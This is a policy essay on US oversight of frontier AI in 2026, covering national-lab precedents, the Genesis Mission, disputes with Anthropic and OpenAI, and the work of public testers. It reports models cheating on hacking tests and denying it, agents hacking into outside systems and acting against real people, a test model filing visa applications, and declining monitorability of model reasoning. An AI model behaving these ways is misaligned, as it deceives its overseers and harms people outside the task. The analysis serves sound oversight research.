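The record of older industries suggests that such openness has limits. In 1984 DuPont, which had run plants in the Manhattan Project, found a chemical from its West Virginia factory in local drinking water and did not tell the residents. A farmer sued in 1999, and his lawyer obtained the company's records through the court. DuPont paid the Environmental Protection Agency $16.5 million in 2005. In 2017, 33 years after the discovery, DuPont and a company it had spun off settled about 3,550 personal claims for $671 million. That delay is closer to the record of Rocky Flats than to OpenAI's quick retreat, but DuPont and its former division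 had to pay the settlement themselves.

| | National laboratory | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim | The president, the department and Congress | Directors and executives |
| Who may halt work | The laboratory's director, the department, or Congress by withholding money | Directors and executives, or a court or regulator where a law allows it |
| What outsiders may see | Budgets, audits and open research, but secret work only with a clearance | What the company publishes or must report, and what leaks or lawsuits bring out |
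| Who pays for harm | Mostly taxpayers, in nuclear accidents | The company and its insurers, until the money runs out |
| Who punishes | The department, Congress and prosecutors | Courts, regulators, investors and customers |

### Public authority with secrecy, or private discretion with critics

A government can order a laboratory it owns to stop work, but it can also classify the evidence that the work should stop, and a scientist who reveals classified information can go to prison. An AI company's secrets have weaker protection. An engineer who reveals them may be fired and face a ruinous lawsuit, but courts can excuse disclosures in the public interest, and rival companies are keen to hire people who leave.

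Secrecy in a state laboratory is sometimes necessary, because a published bomb design would help other countries build a bomb. Some AI research also needs to be kept secret, such as a method for getting past a model's safeguards. But the official who decides what to keep secret may be the one whom disclosure would embarrass. The AEC's 1947 instruction mentioned public opinion and lawsuits, neither of which has anything to do with protecting weapon designs.

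State projects do not have to be secret. Chessen and Martell compare the Manhattan Project with the Apollo Moon programme, which also cost about 0.4% of US national output a year but was civilian and largely public. They argue that secret, centralised AI development would concentrate power and feed public suspicion. After a fire during a test killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967, NASA published a detailed inquiry in April, and Congress held hearings that exposed earlier criticism of the spacecraft's builder. Astronauts flew a redesigned craft in October 1968.

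North American Aviation built the Apollo capsule, and later in 1967 it merged into the company that became Rockwell International. Much the same contractor therefore had to change its methods within two years under an open programme, but went on breaking the law for longer at a secret weapons plant. The comparison is imperfect, because three deaths on a launch pad are impossible to overlook, while waste can seep into the ground unnoticed for years. It still suggests that ownership matters less than whether outsiders can see a failure. But a government that took over frontier AI for military reasons would be more likely to run it like a weapons plant than like Apollo.

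Judging by the historical record may also be unfair to the laboratories. They have existed for 80 years, and O'Leary and Clinton opened their files. The AI companies have had only a few years to cause slow or hidden harm, and nobody has opened their files in the same way. A short list of known failures at OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that it is more accountable than Los Alamos.

In most of these cases, correction began when someone outside the chain of command obtained the facts. Anderson, Welsome, the FBI and the farmer's lawyer all did so, and they succeeded against both public bodies and private companies. Correction was slowest where the people who knew the facts also wanted the work to continue, as at the AEC and Rocky Flats. These cases support separating the overseer from the operator more than they support either public or private ownership. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission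 can refuse a licence to a company it does not own, whereas the Department of Energy had to judge a plant whose output it needed.

Anyone who wanted to put frontier AI under state ownership would have to add that separation. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with the binding authority that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lacks. Existing law protects contractors' employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", and she suggests extending that protection to anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This could matter a great deal at a laboratory where few people see the whole of a project, because an engineer may have good reason to worry without being able to prove a specific danger.

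### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy and the leading AI companies are now working together, which combines the two systems. President Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, November 24, 2025) told the department to build a national platform for AI in science, to link the laboratories' supercomputers, government data, AI models and robotic laboratories. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project. The mission's subjects include nuclear energy and biotechnology, which are both dual-use.

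Private companies supply much of the AI for the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the partners. By July 2026 partners had promised more than $800 million in computing power, access to models, expertise and cash, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The mission's consortium then included all 17 national laboratories, five sites from the nuclear weapons complex and 41 outside organisations. In the same month the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) put the whole effort at more than $5 billion. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) counts 297 projects from the first year.

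The energy secretary is responsible for the mission within the department, and the president's science adviser provides general leadership. The companies' duties are less clear. Federal procurement rules impose disclosure duties on a laboratory's contractor, but a company that merely collaborates has only the duties in its agreement. OpenAI describes its memorandum with the department as a framework for sharing information, with further agreements to follow as projects take shape. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that in these partnerships "we don't go through a long process", according to GovCIO Media (2026). That may suit a fast-moving technology, but officials would normally use the longer process to settle who is responsible for what.

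Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, told FedScoop that the single failure he foresaw was "that we don't move fast enough". The department must promote the mission, run it and judge whether it is safe, much as the AEC had to with nuclear power after 1954. Some of the models will be classified, so outsiders will not be able to judge safety in the department's place.

The Genesis Mission executive order requires "uniform and stringent" controls on data and careful vetting of users. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, note that the order leaves open who may use the platform, and that the government had not finished revising its rules for dangerous biological research when the mission began. They add that private scientists who combine federal models with their own laboratory work may be entirely outside federal research rules.

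The order requires the energy secretary to report to the president every year on the platform's capabilities, its integration with the laboratories, its users, its scientific results, its partnerships and any further powers it needs. The list does not include accidents, misuse or security breaches, and the report does not go to Congress. No one can sue to enforce the order. Congress still controls the budget, because an executive order cannot provide new funding. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes Gil rejecting reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. Legislators can check such a claim against what they appropriated.

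CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* treats the project as a bet that Washington can coordinate agencies, universities, laboratories and companies, and notes that earlier attempts struggled or failed. Poor coordination usually wastes time and money. With AI agents, which carry out tasks without a person approving each step, it could also leave nobody responsible for dealing with a hazard. Gil said in December 2026 that the department was already using agents across the laboratories (Dille, 2026, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*).

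Suppose an agent built on a company's model changes the settings of a chemical process at a national laboratory, and the resulting leak makes neighbours ill. The Price-Anderson Act would not apply, because the accident is not nuclear. The neighbours could sue the contractor that runs the laboratory, but it might reply that the department had approved the agent. The company might say that the laboratory had chosen the agent's instructions and switched off some of its safeguards. If the neighbours sued the government, its lawyers could argue that using agents was a policy judgement. The records might also be split between the company, which would have those of the model's actions, and the laboratory, which would have those of the equipment.

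Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that company law already lets firms deploy AI widely without making clear who is responsible when a system effectively makes the decisions. A partnership with a national laboratory adds a contractor and a government department to those who might be responsible. It may also hide evidence, since federal law lets agencies keep some results of joint research with companies confidential for up to five years.

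The department could prevent much of this by specifying in every agreement who keeps the agents' logs, who may stop an agent, who must report an accident and who pays for it. The order calls for standard terms on data, model sharing and intellectual property, but it leaves those four points to the officials and companies that negotiate each deal.

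## How the US government used its powers over AI companies in 2026

The Department of Energy lists Anthropic as a partner in the Genesis Mission, but early in 2026 the Department of Defense tried to drive the company out of military work. In June the Commerce Department's restrictions led Anthropic to switch off two models, and the White House got OpenAI to hold back a third. No frontier AI law passed by Congress authorised these steps. Officials relied on procurement law, export controls and requests that companies thought it unwise to refuse.

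### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

At the start of 2026 the US armed forces used Anthropic's Claude models fairly widely, mostly through software from Palantir, a data analysis company. Anthropic would not let them use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a person making the decision. In February the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused and lost a contract worth an estimated $200 million.

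The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. A commander also needs to know that a tool will keep working during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that Anthropic should "cross the Rubicon" and let the department set the terms. Amodei replied that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with surveillance data.

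Anthropic's two exceptions did not restrict most military work. In June Amodei told Bloomberg that the company did not know whether Claude had been used in a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International said killed 156 people. If it had, he said, that use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. A supplier's restrictions are therefore a weak safeguard, because they may not cover the most serious errors and the supplier may never learn whether its model was involved.

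The Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms and, as any buyer can, found another supplier within about a day. OpenAI agreed to provide AI for classified systems without the constraints Anthropic had sought, though it said it had kept limits of its own. But the Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department, as Rasser recounts.

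That announcement threatened Anthropic much more than the lost contract did. The contract's $200 million was about 0.3% of the company's annual revenue, which was running at $65 billion in August. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their cloud customers and also sell to the Pentagon. If they had been forced to choose between Claude and their Pentagon business, Anthropic might have lost its main sales channels.

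Anthropic also fitted the legal definition of a supply chain risk poorly. The law defines it as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Anthropic was an American company arguing openly about a contract. According to Amodei, the department had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company drop its restrictions, which would have treated the same product as essential to national defence.

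### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in California on March 9. Later that month Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, blocking most of the designation while the case continued. The department had written in its own records that it designated Anthropic because of the company's "hostile manner through the press". Lin called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", since the First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for criticising it in public.

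The Pentagon had also issued a designation under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that Act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. The United States was at war with Iran, and the judges did not want to make the military prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services". They were ruling on an emergency request and did not finally decide whether the designation was lawful.

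The two orders only partly protected Anthropic. At the end of April the Pentagon was still cancelling contracts and removing Claude from its systems on a 180-day timetable. Anthropic could not work on the systems covered by the 2018 Act, even as a subcontractor. In August Lin ruled that the blacklisting was illegal, but by then most of the 180 days had passed. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven, Palantir's military software.

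Anthropic won its main argument in California but still lost the Pentagon as a customer. That outcome is partly right, because a court can forbid a government to punish a supplier without requiring the government to buy from it. The injunction did remove much of the pressure on other companies to drop Claude. But a smaller company with most of its sales in defence might not have survived five months of litigation.

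### Executive Order 14409

While the lawsuits continued, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April persuaded the administration that it needed a way to examine powerful models. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A model that was poor at hacking would apparently not qualify, even if it was good at helping someone make a pathogen.

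Officials also had 60 days to design the voluntary framework for giving the government access to such models. Under it, a developer could work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The government could have access for up to 30 days before those partners received the model. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and its partners another 12, the public would get the model six weeks after the government did.

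The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways dangerous models could go undetected. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order provided no new money. If the scheme worked, federal computers would hold sensitive details of the most powerful models, making them a target for spies.

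Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This only stops officials from reading that section as permission to create such a requirement, so it is narrower than the ban on licensing that Sacks praised. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and a third prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

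Three days later Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The government wanted to use these models as well as guard against them, which gave it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that made them.

### The June 12 export-control order

Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also makes competing models. About 24 hours later, on the afternoon of Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" in the world.

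Under export law, a foreign person is generally anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee, even if they live in the United States. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. AI companies rarely know their customers' immigration status. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting down both models for everyone, so Americans lost access too.

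The government cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its rules on deemed exports, which treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as exporting it. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China without permission. Chips are physically shipped across a border, but a person using Fable 5 sends a question to a server and gets back an answer. According to a Harvard Law Review analysis cited by Rasser, the software never leaves the country when a foreign national uses a model on an American server.

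Officials could reply that the answers may contain controlled technology, such as a method for breaking into a power station. That argument is reasonable for some answers, but it is much weaker for a nurse in Toronto asking about drug doses, and the letter covered her too. Oddly, under this theory the government might have had more trouble restricting an open-weight model than one that Anthropic could switch off, because export rules generally exempt published software.

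A company has few ways to challenge such a letter. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to consult the public and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. A challenger can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that officials had exceeded their legal powers. Anthropic itself had a reason to negotiate, since it needed the department's goodwill to get its models back.

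Some access returned on June 26, and the public could use Fable 5 again on June 30, 18 days after the letter. If the two models would have earned a tenth of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate, losing them for 18 days would have cost the company about $320 million, minus what customers spent on older Claude models instead. A single letter can therefore cost a developer far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

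Anthropic said that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". Some observers suspected that the letter was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Thierer said in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". The suspicion was understandable, because Michael had called Amodei a liar with "a god-complex".

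But a real security concern would also explain the order. The AI Security Institute had found that an earlier Mythos model was unusually good at simulated attacks, and a reliable way around a newer model's safeguards might have given any customer similar abilities. If officials believed the report, it made sense to act quickly. But a worldwide ban was a crude remedy. Officials could have asked Anthropic to block cybersecurity requests for a few days while an independent tester checked the finding. Rasser's proposed review agency is meant to allow that kind of response.

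### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. It had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities in advance. On June 26 it released the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials, and said the government had asked it to do so. Altman called this "bad news" and told customers that OpenAI had planned an open launch. OpenAI also objected to government-controlled access becoming the long-term norm, according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm.

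No law required the delay, and no official published a reason for it. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The delay lasted about 12 days, so its direct cost to OpenAI was probably modest. But OpenAI had no order to challenge in court, so if officials had withheld approval for six months, it could only have kept waiting or released the models against the government's wishes.

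*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, mid-July 2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration now decided which companies and organisations could use the newest models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the early users themselves. A White House official denied that the government approved releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because officials who control the list of early users can influence a release without formally approving it.

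Choosing early users also gives some organizations an advantage over others. A bank, hospital or power company that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors can repair its software first. Officials may know better than a developer which organizations matter most to national security, but they also have more power to reward political friends.

People with quite different politics objected to this way of working. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said developers now faced an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had neither prepared for them nor hired the experts they needed. His explanation fits the timing, since the government was still designing its tests when it acted against Anthropic and OpenAI.

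### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 set an August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished and that companies would discuss it at a meeting the next day, but the official would not describe its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration did not publish the framework.

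The government had good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to hide its abilities. But officials could publish how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how a company can contest it without revealing the questions. When Conner wrote in Lawfare in October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

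Large developers had an advantage here. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that groups on the left and right wanted the document published. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to enforce a request for information about the document (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

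*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the arrangement is de facto licensing. Conner wrote it for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often opposes the administration, where he is a vice-president. He says officials now decide what standards a new model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. None of the government's steps amounts to licensing by itself, he argues, but together they do. The June order acts as a standing threat, so a company that receives a "voluntary" request knows what may happen if it refuses.

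The June 12 letter was licensing in the strict sense, at least for foreign users. The GPT-5.6 request was not, because OpenAI could lawfully have refused it. Whether it amounted to licensing in practice depends on what OpenAI expected to happen if it refused. Conner has no document in which an official threatened the company, but Anthropic's models were still shut off from the public, and OpenAI's lawyers would probably have seen the risk of refusing without an explicit threat. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of June and July.

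It is harder to say whether the description still fitted in the autumn. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a month after officials finished the framework, and gave it to businesses first. Officials may have approved the model quickly or asked for the staged release, or OpenAI may have chosen to stage it for its own reasons. Nobody outside the government and the companies could count how many applications were refused or measure how long decisions took, as they could with an ordinary licensing authority, which publishes its decisions.

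In Conner's sharpest example, officials working under secret rules could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and refuse the Democratic National Committee, and voters might never find out. There is no evidence that this happened. Conner also accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way. He wants Congress to grant that power openly and for a limited time, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the president.

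### The September accord

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. On September 29, Trump signed a voluntary safety agreement with technology executives, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

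Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft did not sign, nor did Amazon, whose warning had set off the June order. The signatories promised four layers of protection, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists as technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. They also promised to stop their AI tools from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways".

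Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding", but it sets no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On the same day, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, attended the meeting. In 2025, he and his wife gave $25 million to a political fund aligned with Trump. The donation doesn't show that OpenAI bought lenient terms, but a published rule with an independent enforcer would leave less room for that suspicion.

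The accord resembles the commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023, which also carried no penalties. It is more specific about hacking, and it calls for outside auditors and a role for directors. It may also have some indirect force, because the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue a company that misleads its customers. A developer that advertised its audits and then skipped them would risk such a suit, which gives companies a reason to promise only what they already intend to do.

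The first version had no dates, but the companies accepted some at a meeting on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company must set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance.

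These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has done anything at all, which was hard to tell under the 2023 commitments. But the auditors are due to start a month before the companies have to adopt the standards they might be audited against. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and companies don't have to publish the results. Each company also writes its own standards, so two companies could pass their audits with very different levels of care. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as calling the accord "nonbinding" even after the companies had agreed to the dates.

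### The Super Intelligence Force

A new White House task force organized the December meeting. It is called the Super Intelligence Force because Trump told federal agencies, on the day of the accord, to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He announced its leaders on October 4 (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

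The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and decide what the federal government should be responsible for. It adopted its charter at its first meeting on October 15, which started the 120 days, so they should end on February 12, 2027. At the same meeting, it commissioned a study from the president's science advisers. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the advisers will examine the security of computer networks and essential infrastructure, biological security and dual-use uses of AI, and "model control and accountability". The study therefore covers more than Executive Order 14409, whose test covered only hacking.

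Sacks, who opposes broad AI regulation, co-chairs the council of science advisers that will write the study. Michael is building the system through which companies will warn the government about break-ins, failed safeguards and other problems. Anthropic will report its worst incidents to an official who publicly called its chief executive a liar. Both men may do the work fairly, but a company that fears how an official will use its reports has reason to disclose as little as it can.

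The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders then warned all AI companies that the task force would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They did not say when a notification would count as delayed or what the consequences would be. California's law, by comparison, gives developers 15 days to give notice and sets a maximum fine. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

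### By what standard, with what appeal and to what effect

The government's actions in 2026 differed widely in their legal basis and in how far a company could contest them.

| Action | Legal basis | Immediate effect | How to contest it | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designations | Two procurement laws | Pentagon drops Claude and tells contractors to do the same | Federal courts | Judge ruled the blacklisting illegal in August; Pentagon has stopped using Claude |
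| June 12 letter | Export Control Reform Act | Two models shut down worldwide | Lawsuit on narrow grounds | Fable 5 back after 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 request | None | Launch limited to selected partners | Nothing to appeal against | General launch cleared after 12 days |
| August framework | Executive Order 14409 | Government review on secret terms | No right to sue under the order | Still unpublished in October |
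| September accord | None | Six companies promise controls and audits | Not needed, since it is voluntary | First deadlines on December 31 |

The June letter shows how quickly the government can stop an American company's hosted model, even without a law written for AI. It also supports Londoño's complaint that informal control can be harder to contest than a formal system.

The standard officials applied is much less clear. They cited a security concern about Fable 5 without giving Anthropic the details, and let the model return less than three weeks later. Anthropic may have repaired the safeguards, or the danger may have been smaller than it first seemed. Other developers would draw opposite lessons from these two explanations. A developer that wanted to avoid the same treatment could not tell from the government's published statements which tests its model had to pass.

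Project Glasswing had information and independent judgement about a dangerous model, but nobody could impose consequences. In June, by contrast, the government could impose severe consequences within a day, but it apparently acted on one company's report and had no established way to check it. Checking such reports is partly the job of the federal centre that tests AI models, and that centre's independence is disputed.

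Appeals worked best where officials used the most formal power. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's designation because the department had to issue it under a statute and keep records of its reasons, and those records decided the case. The export-control letter offered much narrower grounds for a challenge, and the GPT-5.6 request offered none. Officials who want to avoid the courts therefore have a reason to make informal requests instead of issuing orders. A president could keep making such requests after Congress passed a proper statute, unless the statute required agencies to disclose them.

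The government's actions have probably had little lasting effect on restraint so far. Both companies released stronger models within months. Each stoppage in June affected only one developer, while its competitors kept selling. As in the two-company game, restraining one competitor leaves the other with a strong incentive to go fast. The September accord binds six companies to the same promises but sets no penalty for breaking them.

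Restraining AI companies collectively requires rules that cover every competitor and can be enforced. In 2026 the US government achieved each of these, but not both together. The Super Intelligence Force could recommend combining them, for example by asking Congress to make the accord's audits compulsory and define when officials may suspend a model. Its report is due about six weeks after the new Congress meets. Conner had already suggested that if the old Congress would not hold hearings on the June order and the GPT-5.6 delay, the new one should make those hearings its top priority.

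## Whether public agencies have the expertise and independence to regulate

In June 2026 US officials restricted two Anthropic models after receiving a warning from Amazon. The officials had no established way to check the warning. A public body could check such warnings if it had the expertise to test frontier models and the independence to publish unwelcome results. Britain's AI Security Institute offers the best evidence on expertise. The American testing centre has had more trouble with independence.

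### What a public body can find out

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest test the institute had built, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its staff spent five months designing, building and securing the network with SpecterOps, a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier test networks, the builders left no weak path for a model to find, and they followed many of the practices security experts recommend.

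GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which had helped find the PHP flaws, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Luck is unlikely to explain GPT-6.2 Astra's record, since a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of 12 successes in a row.

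The test was easier than a real attack. The models ran without their cybersecurity safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) therefore cautions that the result does not show that someone using the public version could break into a real company. Testing without safeguards is still useful to a regulator because it shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy or a customer could do after getting around the safeguards.

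The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. A public body can evidently reach an informed judgement about a frontier model. It is less clear what happens when that judgement contradicts the developer's. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched it within days. The institute published its results about two weeks after the launch, which limited what the public could do with them.

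### How quickly tests go out of date

Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his staff had expected the Zero Energy test network to hold "for a lot longer". A test that a model passes every time cannot measure how much stronger the next model is, so the institute will need a harder one. At the median cost, the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra used about $2,000 of computing. The larger expense was five months of skilled work on the network, which the models defeated the first time the institute tried them.

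The institute had also underestimated the pace of change before. It measures the length of cybersecurity tasks a model can complete reliably, in hours of a human expert's time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 had revised that to every 4.7 months. In a year, the length would grow almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Newer models then exceeded the faster projection.

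Test scores can also mislead. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated in the institute's hacking tests, and that most did not admit it when questioned. Testers who look only at the final score may credit a model with a skill it lacks, so they also need to study how it got that score.

Developers often use a second AI model to monitor an agent by reading its actions and written reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make this possible are weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.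 A regulator that relied on monitoring to enforce its rules would have to keep checking that monitoring still worked.

Public testers can also cause harm. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber tests. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that it could resume most testing, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering the design of its tests. The institute deserves credit for disclosing the failure and pausing the tests, but the incident shows that a public tester needs outside oversight as much as a company does.

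### Staff, money and the power to demand access

Money explains some of the difference between the British and American bodies. The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, so the British figure is roughly $80 million. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls the institute's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on promoting AI or on rules for less powerful systems.

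All three compete for staff with companies that pay much more. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, and the general US federal pay scale had a maximum of about $195,000. Leading AI companies offered many researchers more than $300,000, plus shares. Public bodies can still attract people who want to work on safety, but they often recruit them from AI developers and may later lose them to those companies. Banning officials from joining an AI company for two years after they leave would make them less likely to treat a future employer leniently, but it would also make them harder to hire.

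The EU has fewer specialist testers than it needs but much stronger legal powers than the British institute or the US centre. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts to evaluate it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. The British institute and the US centre have relied on agreements with developers. The US centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

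Anyone can test a published open-weight model, and a public body can test a commercial model by buying access to it. It mainly needs the developer's consent to see a model before release, switch off its safeguards, and get enough time to test it. The Zero Energy tests of GPT-6.2 Astra required pre-release access and disabled safeguards. The institute's December report covers only OpenAI's models, but the institute expects to test other developers' models later. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers said they were getting far less time before release, and that high computing costs were adding to the pressure on them.

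Depending on consent also gives testers a reason to soften their criticism, because a developer that can end the arrangement may respond to a harsh public report by denying the institute early access to its next model. A legal right of access would remove that worry, so combining the British institute's skills with the EU's powers would be more useful than having either alone.

### Two ways to lose independence

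Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Political control is a different failure, in which politicians steer a regulator's findings, or its treatment of a particular company, for reasons the law does not allow. Elected officials should decide what a regulator is for and how much risk the public will accept, but not whether a particular model passed a test.

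A regulator captured by industry would clear a dangerous model because its maker is influential. A politically controlled regulator might clear the same model because the president likes the maker, or block a safe model because he dislikes its maker. Keeping an agency at a distance from politicians helps limit political control, but it can leave officials dealing mainly with the companies they regulate. An agency with close ties to a powerful politician may be better able to stand up to those companies, provided the politician wants it to.

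### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its mission toward helping industry. After President Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Little can be inferred from the name alone, since Britain also removed "safety" from its institute's name in 2025 and then expanded the institute.

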